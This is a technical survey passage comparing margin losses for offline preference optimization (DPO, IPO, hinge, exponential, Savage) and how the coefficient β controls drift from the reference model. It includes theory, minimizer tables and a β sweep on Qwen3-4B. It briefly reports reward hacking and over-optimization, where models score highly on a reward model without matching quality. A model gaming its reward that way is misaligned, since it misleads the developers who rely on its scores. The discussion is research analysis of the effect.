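# Does the choice of margin loss matter in preference optimization once regularization strength is tuned?

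## The losses, the coefficient β and the question

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model that shifts the model towards answers people prefer. By this stage the model can already answer prompts, usually because its developers fine-tuned it on example answers. The training data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a response y_w that an annotator preferred, and a response y_l that the annotator rejected. In offline preference optimization, the developers collect all the pairs beforehand and train on that fixed set.

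Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, uses such pairs in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model that scores each response, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn high scores. In 2023 several groups showed that an ordinary loss function on the pairs could replace both steps. The resulting methods include Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC). In their usual form, all three work on a single number per pair, the margin, and differ mainly in the function that turns it into a loss. Each has a coefficient, β, that governs how far the model may move from where it started. A developer choosing among them would like to know whether the function still makes a difference after β and the other training settings are carefully tuned.

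### From rewards to the margin

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. The literature calls this distribution a policy. The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training. Researchers measure how far the trained model has drifted from the reference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over responses generated by the trained model, of the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge.

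RLHF balances reward against drift. It looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where r is the reward and the average runs over the policy's own responses. The penalty has a practical purpose. A reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, and a policy that strays far from them can collect high scores for bad answers. Researchers call the resulting fall in true quality over-optimization.

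Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this objective into a loss on pairs. Their starting point is that the best policy for a given reward has a closed form:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula scales up the reference probability of high-reward responses, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) exactly would take a sum over all possible responses, which is impractical. But solving the equation for the reward gives

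r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

and the last term depends only on the prompt. It cancels when one subtracts the reward of the rejected response from that of the preferred one:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = βρ, with

ρ = log [π_r(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π_r(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

This ρ is the margin. Substituting any policy π for π_r gives an implied reward difference for every pair, so training can fit that difference to the labels without a separate reward model.

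Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, and the trained model gives them −39 and −42. The log-ratios are +1 and −4, so the margin is 5. The margin would also be 5 if the trained model gave them −43 and −46, although both responses would then be less likely than under the reference model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a positive margin shows that the ratio of the two probabilities moved the right way, but does not establish that the model now generates better responses.

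DPO connects reward differences to preference labels with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer y_w is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss, −log σ(βρ). A reward difference of 1 corresponds to 73% of annotators preferring y_w. To represent that difference, the policy needs a margin ρ of 1 when β = 1 and 10 when β = 0.1. At a well-trained optimum, a larger β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference.

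### Six functions of one number

DPO's loss is the loss of logistic regression, with βρ as the score and the annotator's choice as the class. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) replaces the logistic loss with any suitable binary classification loss, f, so that the training loss is the average of f(βρ) over the pairs. Tang and colleagues require f to slope downwards at zero, where training begins, so that the first updates raise the margin. They list six such functions, three of which correspond to existing methods, while the rest had no counterpart in preference optimization.

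| Function | f(βρ) | Where it is lowest | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | nowhere; it keeps falling | DPO |
| Squared | (βρ − 1)² | at βρ = 1; it rises beyond | IPO |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − βρ) | from βρ = 1 onwards; flat | SLiC, normalized |
| Exponential | exp(−βρ) | nowhere; it keeps falling | none before |
| Truncated quadratic | (max(0, 1 − βρ))² | from βρ = 1 onwards; flat | none before |
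| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(βρ))² | nowhere; it keeps falling | none before |

Five of the six losses are convex, meaning that their slope never decreases from left to right. Tang and colleagues present the Savage loss as convex too, but its second derivative is negative wherever βρ is below −ln 2 (about −0.69), so general results about convex losses do not automatically apply to it. When the model ranks a pair badly wrong, the gradient of the logistic loss is close to full strength and that of the exponential loss grows with the error, whereas that of the Savage loss shrinks towards zero. This may help if most such pairs are mislabelled.

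The name SLiC needs some care too. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied the hinge to the model's raw log-probabilities,

max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)),

with no reference policy inside it. A supervised term, which raised the probability of a chosen target response, kept the model near its starting point instead. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, divided each probability by its value under the reference, which gives the hinge in the table, and dropped the supervised term because it brought no significant gain. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, use the name SLiC for this normalized version, and so do Tang and colleagues.

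The two versions of the hinge behave differently. In Liu and colleagues' summarization runs on human-labelled pairs, the normalized hinge's output beat the reference summaries in 66.6% of a judge model's comparisons, against 60.5% for the raw hinge at the same coefficient. Under the reward model used to guide checkpoint selection, the raw hinge did better, with 86.9% against 83.9%. Liu and colleagues interpret the raw hinge's pattern as reward hacking, meaning high scores without matching quality. A result for the original SLiC is therefore weak evidence about the hinge as a margin loss.

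### The same β on different scales

Papers write the squared loss in two ways, and the same β puts the minimum at a different ρ in each. The form in the table, (βρ − 1)², is lowest at ρ = 1/β. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024), which introduced IPO, uses a loss that is lowest at ρ = 1/(2β), with τ in place of β.

The extra half comes from IPO's derivation, which uses the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative instead of a Bradley–Terry reward. Each labelled pair then enters the loss in both orders, with a target of 1/β for the margin in one order and 0 in the other, and the single value that best fits both is their mean, 1/(2β). In this convention β is the coefficient on the KL penalty in IPO's objective, while in the other convention the printed β is twice that coefficient.

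When β = 0.1, the loss (βρ − 1)² has a target margin of 10, at which the odds of y_w against y_l are about 22,000 times their value under the reference. The loss (ρ − 1/(2β))² has a target of 5, at which the odds are about 148 times their reference value. To get a target of 5 from the first formula, a developer has to set β = 0.2.

Both conventions remain in use. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) and *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) include the half. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) omit it. Calandriello and colleagues include the half and Tang and colleagues do not, even though the two teams overlap heavily.

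Constant factors also vary. Azar and colleagues put the coefficient in front of the square, while the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes (βρ − 1/2)². Such factors don't change the target, but they change the slope at the start of training and therefore the suitable learning rate.

| Squared loss as printed | Target for ρ at β = 0.1 | Slope in ρ at the start |
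| --- | --- | --- |
| (βρ − 1)² | 10 | −0.2 |
| (ρ − 1/(2β))² | 5 | −10 |
| β(ρ − 1/(2β))² | 5 | −1 |
| (βρ − 1/2)² | 5 | −0.1 |

The notation also varies in other ways. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) weights the KL penalty by 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. Liu and colleagues call the coefficient inside the loss γ and use β for the step that samples new response pairs. Their standard setting is γ = 0.05 and β = 0.5, and only γ is comparable to DPO's β. A table that lists "β = 0.1" for every method may therefore cover quite different regularization strengths, in addition to any differences in the shapes of the loss functions.

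### What "matters" and "tuned" mean

Whether the function matters depends on what one compares, and people who disagree about it are sometimes comparing different things.

In the narrowest sense, the choice of loss matters if it changes the best score after tuning. To test this, one searches over settings for each loss and compares the best model from each search. This is the right test for a developer who will release one model and can pay for the search.

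A fuller comparison looks at the quality–KL frontier, the best quality each loss reaches at each level of KL divergence. Quality usually means a reward score or a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a fixed opponent's. Two losses could reach the same peak quality while one gives better responses at low KL divergence. This would matter to someone who plans to stop well short of the peak to preserve the model's other abilities.

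Losses can also differ in their sensitivity to a badly chosen β, meaning how much quality drops when a developer sets β to, say, ten times or a tenth of its best value. For developers who copy a published recipe without searching for the best β, this sensitivity may matter more than the quality a loss reaches when β is well tuned.

A loss is stable across seeds if repeat runs with the same settings give similar results. When results vary widely, a comparison based on single runs will mislead, and average scores hide the advantage of a loss whose results vary less. DPO can be sensitive to both β and the seed. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO over a dense grid of β values. In Mistral-7B, the combined margins on a set of logic probes turned positive only in a narrow band around β = 0.01, and results at the edges of the band changed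 with the seed. Qwen-1.5-7B showed smooth trade-offs under the same sweep. The sweep covered only DPO, so it doesn't show whether a different loss function would widen the band.

Tuning has to cover at least β, the learning rate and the stopping step, separately for each loss, because all three affect drift. A comparison needs to match effective regularization, which is the restraint on drift that a run achieves through its loss shape, β, learning rate and number of steps. A study that tunes β at one shared learning rate may favour whichever loss suits that rate, since in most of these losses β also scales the size of each update. A study that trains every model for a full epoch can penalize a loss that would have done best if stopped early. Developers still search over such settings for DPO; *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, documents sweeps over learning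 rate, β and batch size.

The choice of values to search matters as much as the decision to search. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) lists 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 as candidates for DPO's β, and 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for IPO's coefficient. Separate grids make sense because the same value can regularize the two losses by different amounts. But if the best value for one loss lies at or beyond the edge of its grid, the search may miss that loss's peak, and the comparison would then understate how well it can perform.

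Training statistics aren't a reliable way to pick the best model either. Kruzhilov shows DPO runs at different β whose loss curves nearly coincide while their KL divergence from the reference differs several-fold. On LLaMA-2-7B, Pollanen found a correlation of −0.91 between the DPO margin and performance on the logic probes, so picking the run with the widest margin would have tended to pick a model that reasons worse. Selection has to use a measure of the responses themselves, and the same measure for every loss.

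### Two answers

One answer is that the choice of loss matters little once β is tuned. On this view, the losses differ mostly in how strongly they restrain the model at a given β, and a developer can compensate by changing β or stopping training at a different step. Tang and colleagues reach this view because the losses they tested gave similar trade-offs between KL divergence and quality, although the best β varied from one loss to another.

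The other answer is that some differences remain after tuning. Azar and colleagues consider pairs on which every label agrees. For these pairs, the logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so its optimum gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. By contrast, IPO's optimum has a finite margin, which β controls. Experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also support this answer. In their summarization runs, IPO seemed less prone to over-optimization than DPO and SLiC, which performed similarly, and it generally ended with a lower KL divergence at the same β.

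These positions conflict less than they seem to. Azar and colleagues' argument concerns the end point of training, and they acknowledge that early stopping can curb the problem. Tang and colleagues would also predict that the squared loss gives a lower KL divergence at equal β. The remaining disagreement is whether one loss still gives better responses when the models have drifted equally far, or when each loss runs at its own best settings. Part of this is the mathematical question of how much of the difference between two losses can be offset by changing β.

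## Theory: how far rescaling β can turn one loss into another

Changing β stretches or compresses the graph of f(βρ) horizontally. Multiplying the loss by a constant rescales the graph vertically, which acts much like changing the learning rate. If these two operations could turn one loss exactly into another, tuning would remove the difference between them. No two of the six functions can be matched this way over their whole range. How closely they match depends on how far βρ moves from zero during training and on how strongly annotators agree.

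### Close to the starting point

Every run begins with the trained model equal to the reference, so every margin begins at zero. Tang and colleagues approximate a smooth loss around that point by the first terms of its Taylor series:

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βρ + ½f″(0)β²ρ².

Since f′(0) is negative, minimizing the middle term raises the margin. The last term grows with the square of the margin and holds it back. Completing the square turns the sum into a constant plus a multiple of (β′ρ − 1)², where

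β′ = β · f″(0)/|f′(0)|.

Near zero, a smooth loss acts like the squared loss with coefficient β′. The logistic loss has slope −1/2 and curvature 1/4 at zero, so DPO with β = 0.2 initially acts like the squared loss with coefficient 0.1.

| Loss | Slope f′(0) | Curvature f″(0) | Ratio β′/β | β that gives β′ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.2 |
| Squared | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
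| Exponential | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Truncated quadratic | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Savage | −1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.2 |
| Hinge | −1 | 0 | undefined in practice | none |

The hinge loss is linear until βρ = 1, so its curvature at zero is zero and the formula gives β′ = 0, which would mean no restraint. But the hinge stops falling at ρ = 1/β, and all of its restraint comes from that corner, which an expansion around zero does not capture.

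Completing the square also leaves a factor of f′(0)²/(2f″(0)) in front, which Tang and colleagues drop. This factor, like the constant factors in the printed versions of the squared loss, affects the suitable learning rate but not the target. At equal β′, the squared loss starts with twice the slope in ρ of the logistic and exponential losses and four times that of the Savage loss. Optimizers such as Adam cancel most of the effect of a constant factor because they normalize the size of each step.

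As the margin grows, the approximation worsens at a different rate for each loss. The next table gives each loss's slope at increasing margins as a fraction of its starting slope, with all four losses set to the same β′.

| β′ρ | Squared | Logistic | Exponential | Savage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

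The logistic loss stays close to the squared loss over the first half of the distance to the target, because its third derivative is zero at the origin. At the target, where the squared loss has zero slope, the logistic loss still has about a quarter of its initial slope and the exponential loss more than a third.

Tang and colleagues describe the expansion as valid while the model has not moved far from the reference. More exactly, βρ has to be small. Raising β shrinks the margin at the optimum but leaves βρ unchanged there, so it doesn't make the approximation more accurate for a fully trained model. The approximation is accurate early in a run, and for pairs on which annotators are almost evenly split. With a very small β and a short run, βρ may stay so close to zero that even the quadratic term has little effect. All six losses are then nearly linear, and neither β nor the choice of function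 changes much besides the step size.

### The margin at which each loss settles

To see what happens further out, take a single pair of responses that many annotators have compared, and let p be the share who prefer the first. A label in the opposite order flips the sign of the margin. With u = βρ, the average loss is therefore

p·f(u) + (1 − p)·f(−u).

Mey and Loog (2019), in *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation*, study the value of u that minimizes this average and ask when one can recover p from it. Setting the derivative to zero gives a formula that appears in *Composite Binary Losses* (2009):

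p = f′(−u) / (f′(−u) + f′(u)).

For the logistic loss the right-hand side is σ(u), so the minimizer is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). For the exponential loss it is σ(2u), which gives half the log-odds. For the squared loss it is (1 + u)/2, so u = 2p − 1, and the truncated quadratic has the same minimizer as long as the annotators are not unanimous. The hinge loss has a corner at its minimum, so the formula does not apply there. Its minimizer is +1 when p is above one half and −1 when p is below, so a 51% majority and a 99% majority produce the same margin.

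The Savage loss appears in two versions that differ only in how they scale β. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos, in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification*, built the original by combining the minimum expected value of the squared loss, up to a constant factor, with the S-shaped curve that logistic regression uses to turn scores into probabilities. Their version contains exp(2u), and its expected value is lowest when u is half the log-odds. Tang and colleagues write exp(u), which moves the minimizer to the full log-odds. The original at β = 0.1 is therefore the same loss as the later version at β = 0.2.

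The last three columns below give the β at which each loss settles at the same margin as the squared loss with β = 1.

| Loss | Minimizer u, for p above ½ | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | log(p/(1 − p)) | 2.03 | 2.75 | 4.69 |
| Savage | log(p/(1 − p)) | 2.03 | 2.75 | 4.69 |
| Exponential | ½ log(p/(1 − p)) | 1.01 | 1.37 | 2.34 |
| Squared | 2p − 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
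| Truncated quadratic | 2p − 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge | 1 | 5.00 | 1.25 | 1.02 |

No single β makes the logistic loss match the squared loss on every pair, because the required ratio depends on p. The ratio approaches 2 as p approaches one half, where the curvature calculation also applies and gives the same value. It is larger for pairs with clear majorities.

Suppose a developer matches the two losses at p = 0.9, using β = 0.1 for the squared loss and 0.275 for the logistic. Both losses then produce a margin of 8.0 on pairs with a 90% majority. On pairs with a 60% majority, the squared loss produces a margin of 2.0 and the logistic 1.5. At 99%, the margins are 9.8 and 16.7. The logistic loss therefore moves the model less than the squared loss on contested pairs and more on near-unanimous ones. Two models trained this way could drift by similar amounts on average but on different prompts.

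The logistic and exponential losses, by contrast, match exactly at every p when the exponential loss uses half the β. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a lemma that explains why rescaling works for this pair but fails for the squared loss. The lemma covers proper losses, whose average is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. Multiplying such a loss by a constant stretches the curve that connects scores to probabilities by the same constant. The logistic and exponential losses have S-shaped curves that are stretched copies of each other, while the squared loss has a straight line, which stretching can't turn into an S-curve.

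Tang and colleagues state that the logistic loss needs a higher β than the squared and hinge losses for the same level of regularization. For the squared loss, the minimizers are consistent with this at every level of annotator agreement. For the hinge, they are consistent with it only when more than about 73% of annotators agree. Below that, the logistic minimizer, which equals the log-odds, is smaller than the hinge minimizer of 1. When 60% agree, the hinge margin is about two and a half times the logistic margin at the same β. On a dataset made up mostly of closely split pairs, the hinge could therefore need a higher β than the logistic loss.

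### When margins are not free

These figures assume that training can set each margin independently and that it reaches the minimum of the loss, but neither assumption holds exactly for a language model.

If the data compare several responses to one prompt, the margin of A over B plus that of B over C must equal the margin of A over C. Log-odds in the Bradley–Terry model add up in the same way, so the logistic loss can reach its minimizer on all three pairs at once. The squared loss generally cannot, because its minimizers, the values 2p − 1, do not add up this way. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, Bradley–Terry implies that 93% prefer A to C. The separate minimizers of the squared loss are then 0.20, 0.80 and 0.86, but the first two would require the third to be 1.00. With equal weight on each pair, the margins that minimize the total squared loss are 0.15, 0.75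 and 0.91.

The compromise makes the two losses more alike. With free margins, the β ratio that matches the logistic to the squared loss is 2.03, 2.75 and 3.02 on the three pairs. With linked margins it is 2.63, 2.91 and 2.87, so a single ratio of about 2.8 nearly matches the losses on all three. Pairs from different prompts also affect one another because the same network produces every response, but that effect can't be calculated by hand.

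The value of p is an idealization. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so the observed share is always 0 or 1, where the logistic minimizer is infinite. An intermediate p can then arise only if the network treats similar pairs alike and their labels disagree.

### Slopes at large margins

Tang and colleagues also group the losses by how they behave at large margins. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses never stop falling, so the margin of a consistently labelled pair keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The hinge, truncated quadratic and squared losses stop falling at βρ = 1, and Tang and colleagues regard them as more strongly regularized at a fixed β.

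Under the losses that keep falling, margin growth slows considerably. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the DPO gradient, in which each pair has the weight σ(−βρ), which is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 at βρ = 2 and 0.007 at βρ = 5. If gradient descent acted directly on u for a pair with unanimous labels, each further unit of u would eventually take about 2.7 times as many steps as the unit before under both the logistic and exponential losses. Under the Savage loss, whose slope falls off as exp(−2u), it would take about 7.4 times as many. A model trained with a loss that has no finite optimum can therefore still end at a moderate margin, but that margin then depends on the learning rate and the stopping step as well as on β.

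The shape of the tail also matters to a more theoretical dispute about which losses are sound models of preference. Zhou and colleagues prove that any strictly decreasing function of the margin, convex or not, can serve as part of a proper loss under a broad class of models of human choice. This undercuts two arguments for the logistic loss, that only it fits a model of how people choose and that a loss should be convex. The full squared loss falls outside the theorem because it rises again once the margin passes its target. In its place, Zhou and colleagues list a variant that stays flat beyond the target. Their objection is about what the loss estimates and doesn't imply that a model trained with the full squared loss will give worse responses.

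### What a sweep over β should show

The two accounts differ on which loss the exponential loss most resembles. Its curvature at zero groups it with the squared loss, since both have a ratio of 1, but its minimizers and tail group it with the logistic loss. Its optimal margin is exactly half the logistic margin for every p, whereas the ratio of its margin to that of the squared loss grows without limit as annotators approach unanimity.

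If a loss's curvature determines how strongly it restrains the model, a sweep over β should show the exponential, squared and truncated quadratic losses reaching a given KL divergence at the same β. Model quality should also peak at a shared β for these three losses, and at twice that β for the logistic and Savage losses. If the loss's minimizer and tails determine the restraint instead, quality should peak at the lowest β for the squared and truncated quadratic losses, at a higher β for the exponential loss, and at twice the exponential's β for the logistic and Savage losses. The gap in best β between the squared loss and the exponential, logistic and Savage losses should also widen on data with clearer majorities.

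A sweep that raises β by factors of ten mostly hides a twofold difference in the best β. On such a grid, the curvature account predicts that all five smooth losses peak at about the same point, while the tail account allows a visible gap between the two quadratic losses and the other three. Tang and colleagues measured similar best β values for the exponential and logistic losses. This fits their theory's argument about tails but not its curvature ratio, although they describe their results as agreeing with theory.

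Both accounts predict only which β in one loss corresponds to which β in another. Neither implies that one loss performs better than another when each is at its best β. For that to happen, performance would have to depend on how a loss distributes a given amount of drift among the pairs, or on the path training takes.

### Equal optima and unequal runs

*Generalized Preference Optimization* proves that the global minimizer of a margin loss f is also the best KL-regularized policy for a reward function fitted by minimizing the same f on the same pairs. The proof reuses the substitution behind DPO, which turns the reward-fitting problem into the policy-fitting problem. This theorem can easily give the impression that all margin losses produce the same policy.

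But the theorem connects a one-step method with a two-step method that uses the same function f, and a different f leads to a different reward function. The logistic loss recovers the Bradley–Terry reward, up to a constant. The squared loss recovers, up to shift and scale, the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative. These two rewards generally have different optimal policies.

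Two losses with identical minimizers can still produce different models in training. The logistic loss at β = 0.2 and the exponential loss at β = 0.1 have the same slope and curvature at ρ = 0, and the same optimal margin for every p. But the exponential slope equals the logistic slope multiplied by cosh(0.1ρ), which is 1 at zero, 3.8 at a margin of 20 or −20, and 27 at 40 or −40. Because this factor is the same for ρ and −ρ, it cancels when one solves for the optimum of a single pair, but not across a batch of pairs with different margins. There, the exponential loss gives far more weight than the logistic loss to pairs that the model ranks badly wrong. If the network cannot fit every pair, or if training stops early, the two losses will produce different models.

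Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that DPO and RLHF share an optimum when the policy can be any distribution. Their optima can differ when something restricts the policy, such as early stopping, weight decay or limited model capacity. In a test with three possible responses, they added the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives. The solutions agreed without the penalty and differed more as it grew. By the same reasoning, two margin losses that share an optimum over all policies may have different optima over a restricted set.

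The performance gap between DPO and RLHF can favor either method. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs one case with a restricted set of policies in which DPO stays at the reference model while RLHF finds the best available policy. In another case, a more flexible reward model overfits, and RLHF does worse than DPO. These examples prove that a gap is possible, but they don't show how often one occurs in practice or how large it is.

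Other properties are the same for every choice of f in the family. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows that, when preference probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, the optima of both DPO and IPO approach the reference as β grows and put all probability on the single most preferred response as β shrinks. In the paper's experiment, three responses had true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and both losses concentrated on the first response when the coefficient was 0.00001. The two losses therefore have the same limits but differ at intermediate values of β.

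The same paper proves, under mild assumptions, that no loss of this kind can both improve a model on prompts where the reference is poor and leave it unchanged where the reference is already ideal. Suppose, for example, that 90% of annotators prefer one response and the reference already gives it odds of 9 to 1. At β = 1, the logistic optimum raises the odds to 81 to 1 and the squared optimum to about 20 to 1. Both overshoot because the loss depends only on the change from the reference, regardless of whether the reference was right.

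A reference that strongly favours the wrong response causes the opposite problem. With a 90% majority and β = 0.1, the logistic optimum has a margin of 22. If the reference gives the rejected response a log-probability more than 22 higher than the preferred one, the optimal policy still favours the rejected response. The logistic minimizer does not depend on which response the reference favours, so if the labels reflect the true preference probabilities, the DPO and RLHF optima still coincide, and both rank the pair wrongly. The calculation above therefore supports a narrower claim than Yang and colleagues' conclusion that DPO and RLHF have different objectives in this case. A smaller β corrects the ranking under any of the six losses.

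### Why the penalty is not the KL divergence

In the expansion around zero, the penalty is the average of ½ρ² over the pairs in the dataset. RLHF instead penalizes the KL divergence, an average over responses that the trained model generates. Tang and colleagues show that the gradients of the two penalties would point in the same direction if the pairs came from the trained model and were treated as fixed during differentiation.

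*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) examines this relation for single responses. Half the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but its gradient equals the KL gradient when averaged over the trained model's own responses. The plain log-ratio is an unbiased estimate, but its gradient averages to zero because differentiating it doesn't account for how changing the model changes which responses it samples. When Tang and Munos used that gradient to reduce the KL divergence in a small simulation, the divergence rose. The squared log-ratio's average gradient matches the KL gradient only if the responses are freshly sampled from the current model, which offline training doesn't do.

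A penalty computed on a fixed dataset can miss drift from the reference completely. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the data compare only A with B. If the trained model's probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the margin between A and B is still zero and so is the penalty, but the KL divergence is 0.83. At ρ = 0 the model preserves only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each pair, although Tang and colleagues write that it matches the reference on every response in the data.

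Even when drift makes the penalty nonzero, gradient descent on the penalty can fail to remove the drift. Tang and colleagues built a one-dimensional example in which the reference is a mixture of three bell curves and the trained distribution is the same mixture shifted by an amount c. The data come from three narrower bell curves at other positions. Both the KL divergence and the squared penalty are zero at c = 0, but the penalty has other local minima, some at values of c far from zero. Gradient descent on the penalty could stop at one of these and leave the KL divergence large.

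Tang and colleagues then tracked the penalty and the KL divergence while training summarization models. With a large β, the penalty stayed low and the two moved together. With a small β, the penalty grew quickly and predicted the KL divergence poorly. Where they moved together, the penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30, so each grew by a factor of about 100. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that small changes in the penalty cause much larger changes in KL divergence, but the KL divergence changed more only in absolute terms, by about ten times as much.

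The pattern was similar for all six losses, though the KL divergence varied slightly more under the logistic loss. Equal values of β′, or even equal average squared margins on the training pairs, therefore don't guarantee that two models have the same KL divergence. To compare losses at the same KL divergence, researchers have to measure it on responses sampled from each trained model.

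## Training experiments: what changing β changes

In the previous section, β affects the optima only by restraining drift from the reference. During training, β also multiplies the gradient. Kruzhilov separates these two roles for DPO and shows that, at a fixed learning rate, lowering β can leave the model closer to the reference instead of farther away.

### How β enters each update

The DPO loss on one pair is log(1 + exp(−βρ)), and its derivative with respect to the margin is

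−β · σ(−βρ).

The factor σ(−βρ), the pair weight from the previous section, restrains training because it falls from one half as the margin grows, and it falls sooner when β is larger. The β in front only scales the update. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient, so halving β halves the first step, as halving the learning rate would.

To estimate where a run ends up, Kruzhilov assumes that a pair stops moving the model once the size of its gradient falls below a tolerance, τ. This single number stands in for everything that ends a run in practice, including the noise from random batches, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−βρ) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

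ρ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

The gradient is largest at the start, where its size is β/2. If β is at or below 2τ, the gradient is within the tolerance τ from the first step, and the model should barely move. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Just above it, the final margin ρ* rises with β, because a larger initial gradient moves the model further before the gradient falls to τ. The margin peaks at about 0.28/τ when β ≈ 4.6τ, then falls roughly as log(β/τ)/β. Raising β therefore reduces drift, as most descriptions say it does, only when β is above that peak.

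The tolerance τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, because a higher rate turns the same gradient into a larger step. Doubling the learning rate should therefore halve both τ and the β at which drift peaks. The location of the peak depends on the training setup and is not fixed by DPO itself.

This may explain why descriptions of β sometimes contradict each other. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a separate β for each pair, associates larger values with stronger updates and smaller values with tighter anchoring to the reference, the reverse of the usual account. Its description fits the first steps under SGD and any run with β below the peak, but it is wrong for a long run with β above the peak.

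### The HelpSteer3 sweep

Kruzhilov tested the prediction on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, using HelpSteer3, a public set of human preference pairs. The main runs used SGD with a learning rate of 0.0002 for six epochs, with five seeds at each of four β values. At the first logged step, the average gradient size divided by β was constant to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of β, as the formula requires. The final KL divergence per token was 0.04 at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. The smallest β therefore produced the smallest divergence, but it would have produced the largest if β only restrained drift.

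A denser grid of β values, with one to five seeds each, shows both slopes. The last column below is β times the mean margin on validation pairs.

| β | KL per token | Mean margin ρ | β × mean ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0.03 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 0.24 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 3.7 |

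The peak lies between 0.0025 and 0.003, which implies a τ of about 0.0006. Fitting the formula to the whole curve of mean margins gives nearly the same τ, but both estimates come from the same sweep, so their agreement is not an independent test. The fit also requires a free vertical scale of about 0.35, because the formula gives the upper limit for one idealized pair and the average validation margin is well below it.

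Training still changes the model inside the dead zone. With τ at 0.0006, the zone extends to β = 0.0012, yet the model trained at β = 0.001 had a KL divergence of 0.35 per token. A simpler explanation fits the results at the two lowest values of β. While βρ is close to zero, each step raises the margin by about half the product of β, the learning rate and the squared norm of the margin's gradient. Summing these increases over the run, with Kruzhilov's figures for the learning-rate schedule and the initial gradient, gives margins of about 14 at β = 0.0005 and 28 at β = 0.001, close to the measured 16 and 28. The margins seem to have still been rising steadily when training ended, so more steps or a higher learning rate would probably have raised them further.

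The last column of the table shows the product of β and the average margin. Up to the peak, this product stays below 0.4, where the smooth losses have similar shapes. At the two smallest values of β, it is so close to zero that all six losses are practically straight lines. A sweep that stays below 0.4 would therefore mostly compare the losses' step sizes.

### Equal losses, unequal drift

The DPO loss depends on β and the margin ρ only through their product. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first model has moved its log-probabilities twice as far. Kruzhilov looked for this effect in training by comparing pairs of runs with equal β times learning rate, so that both would slow down at about the same βρ.

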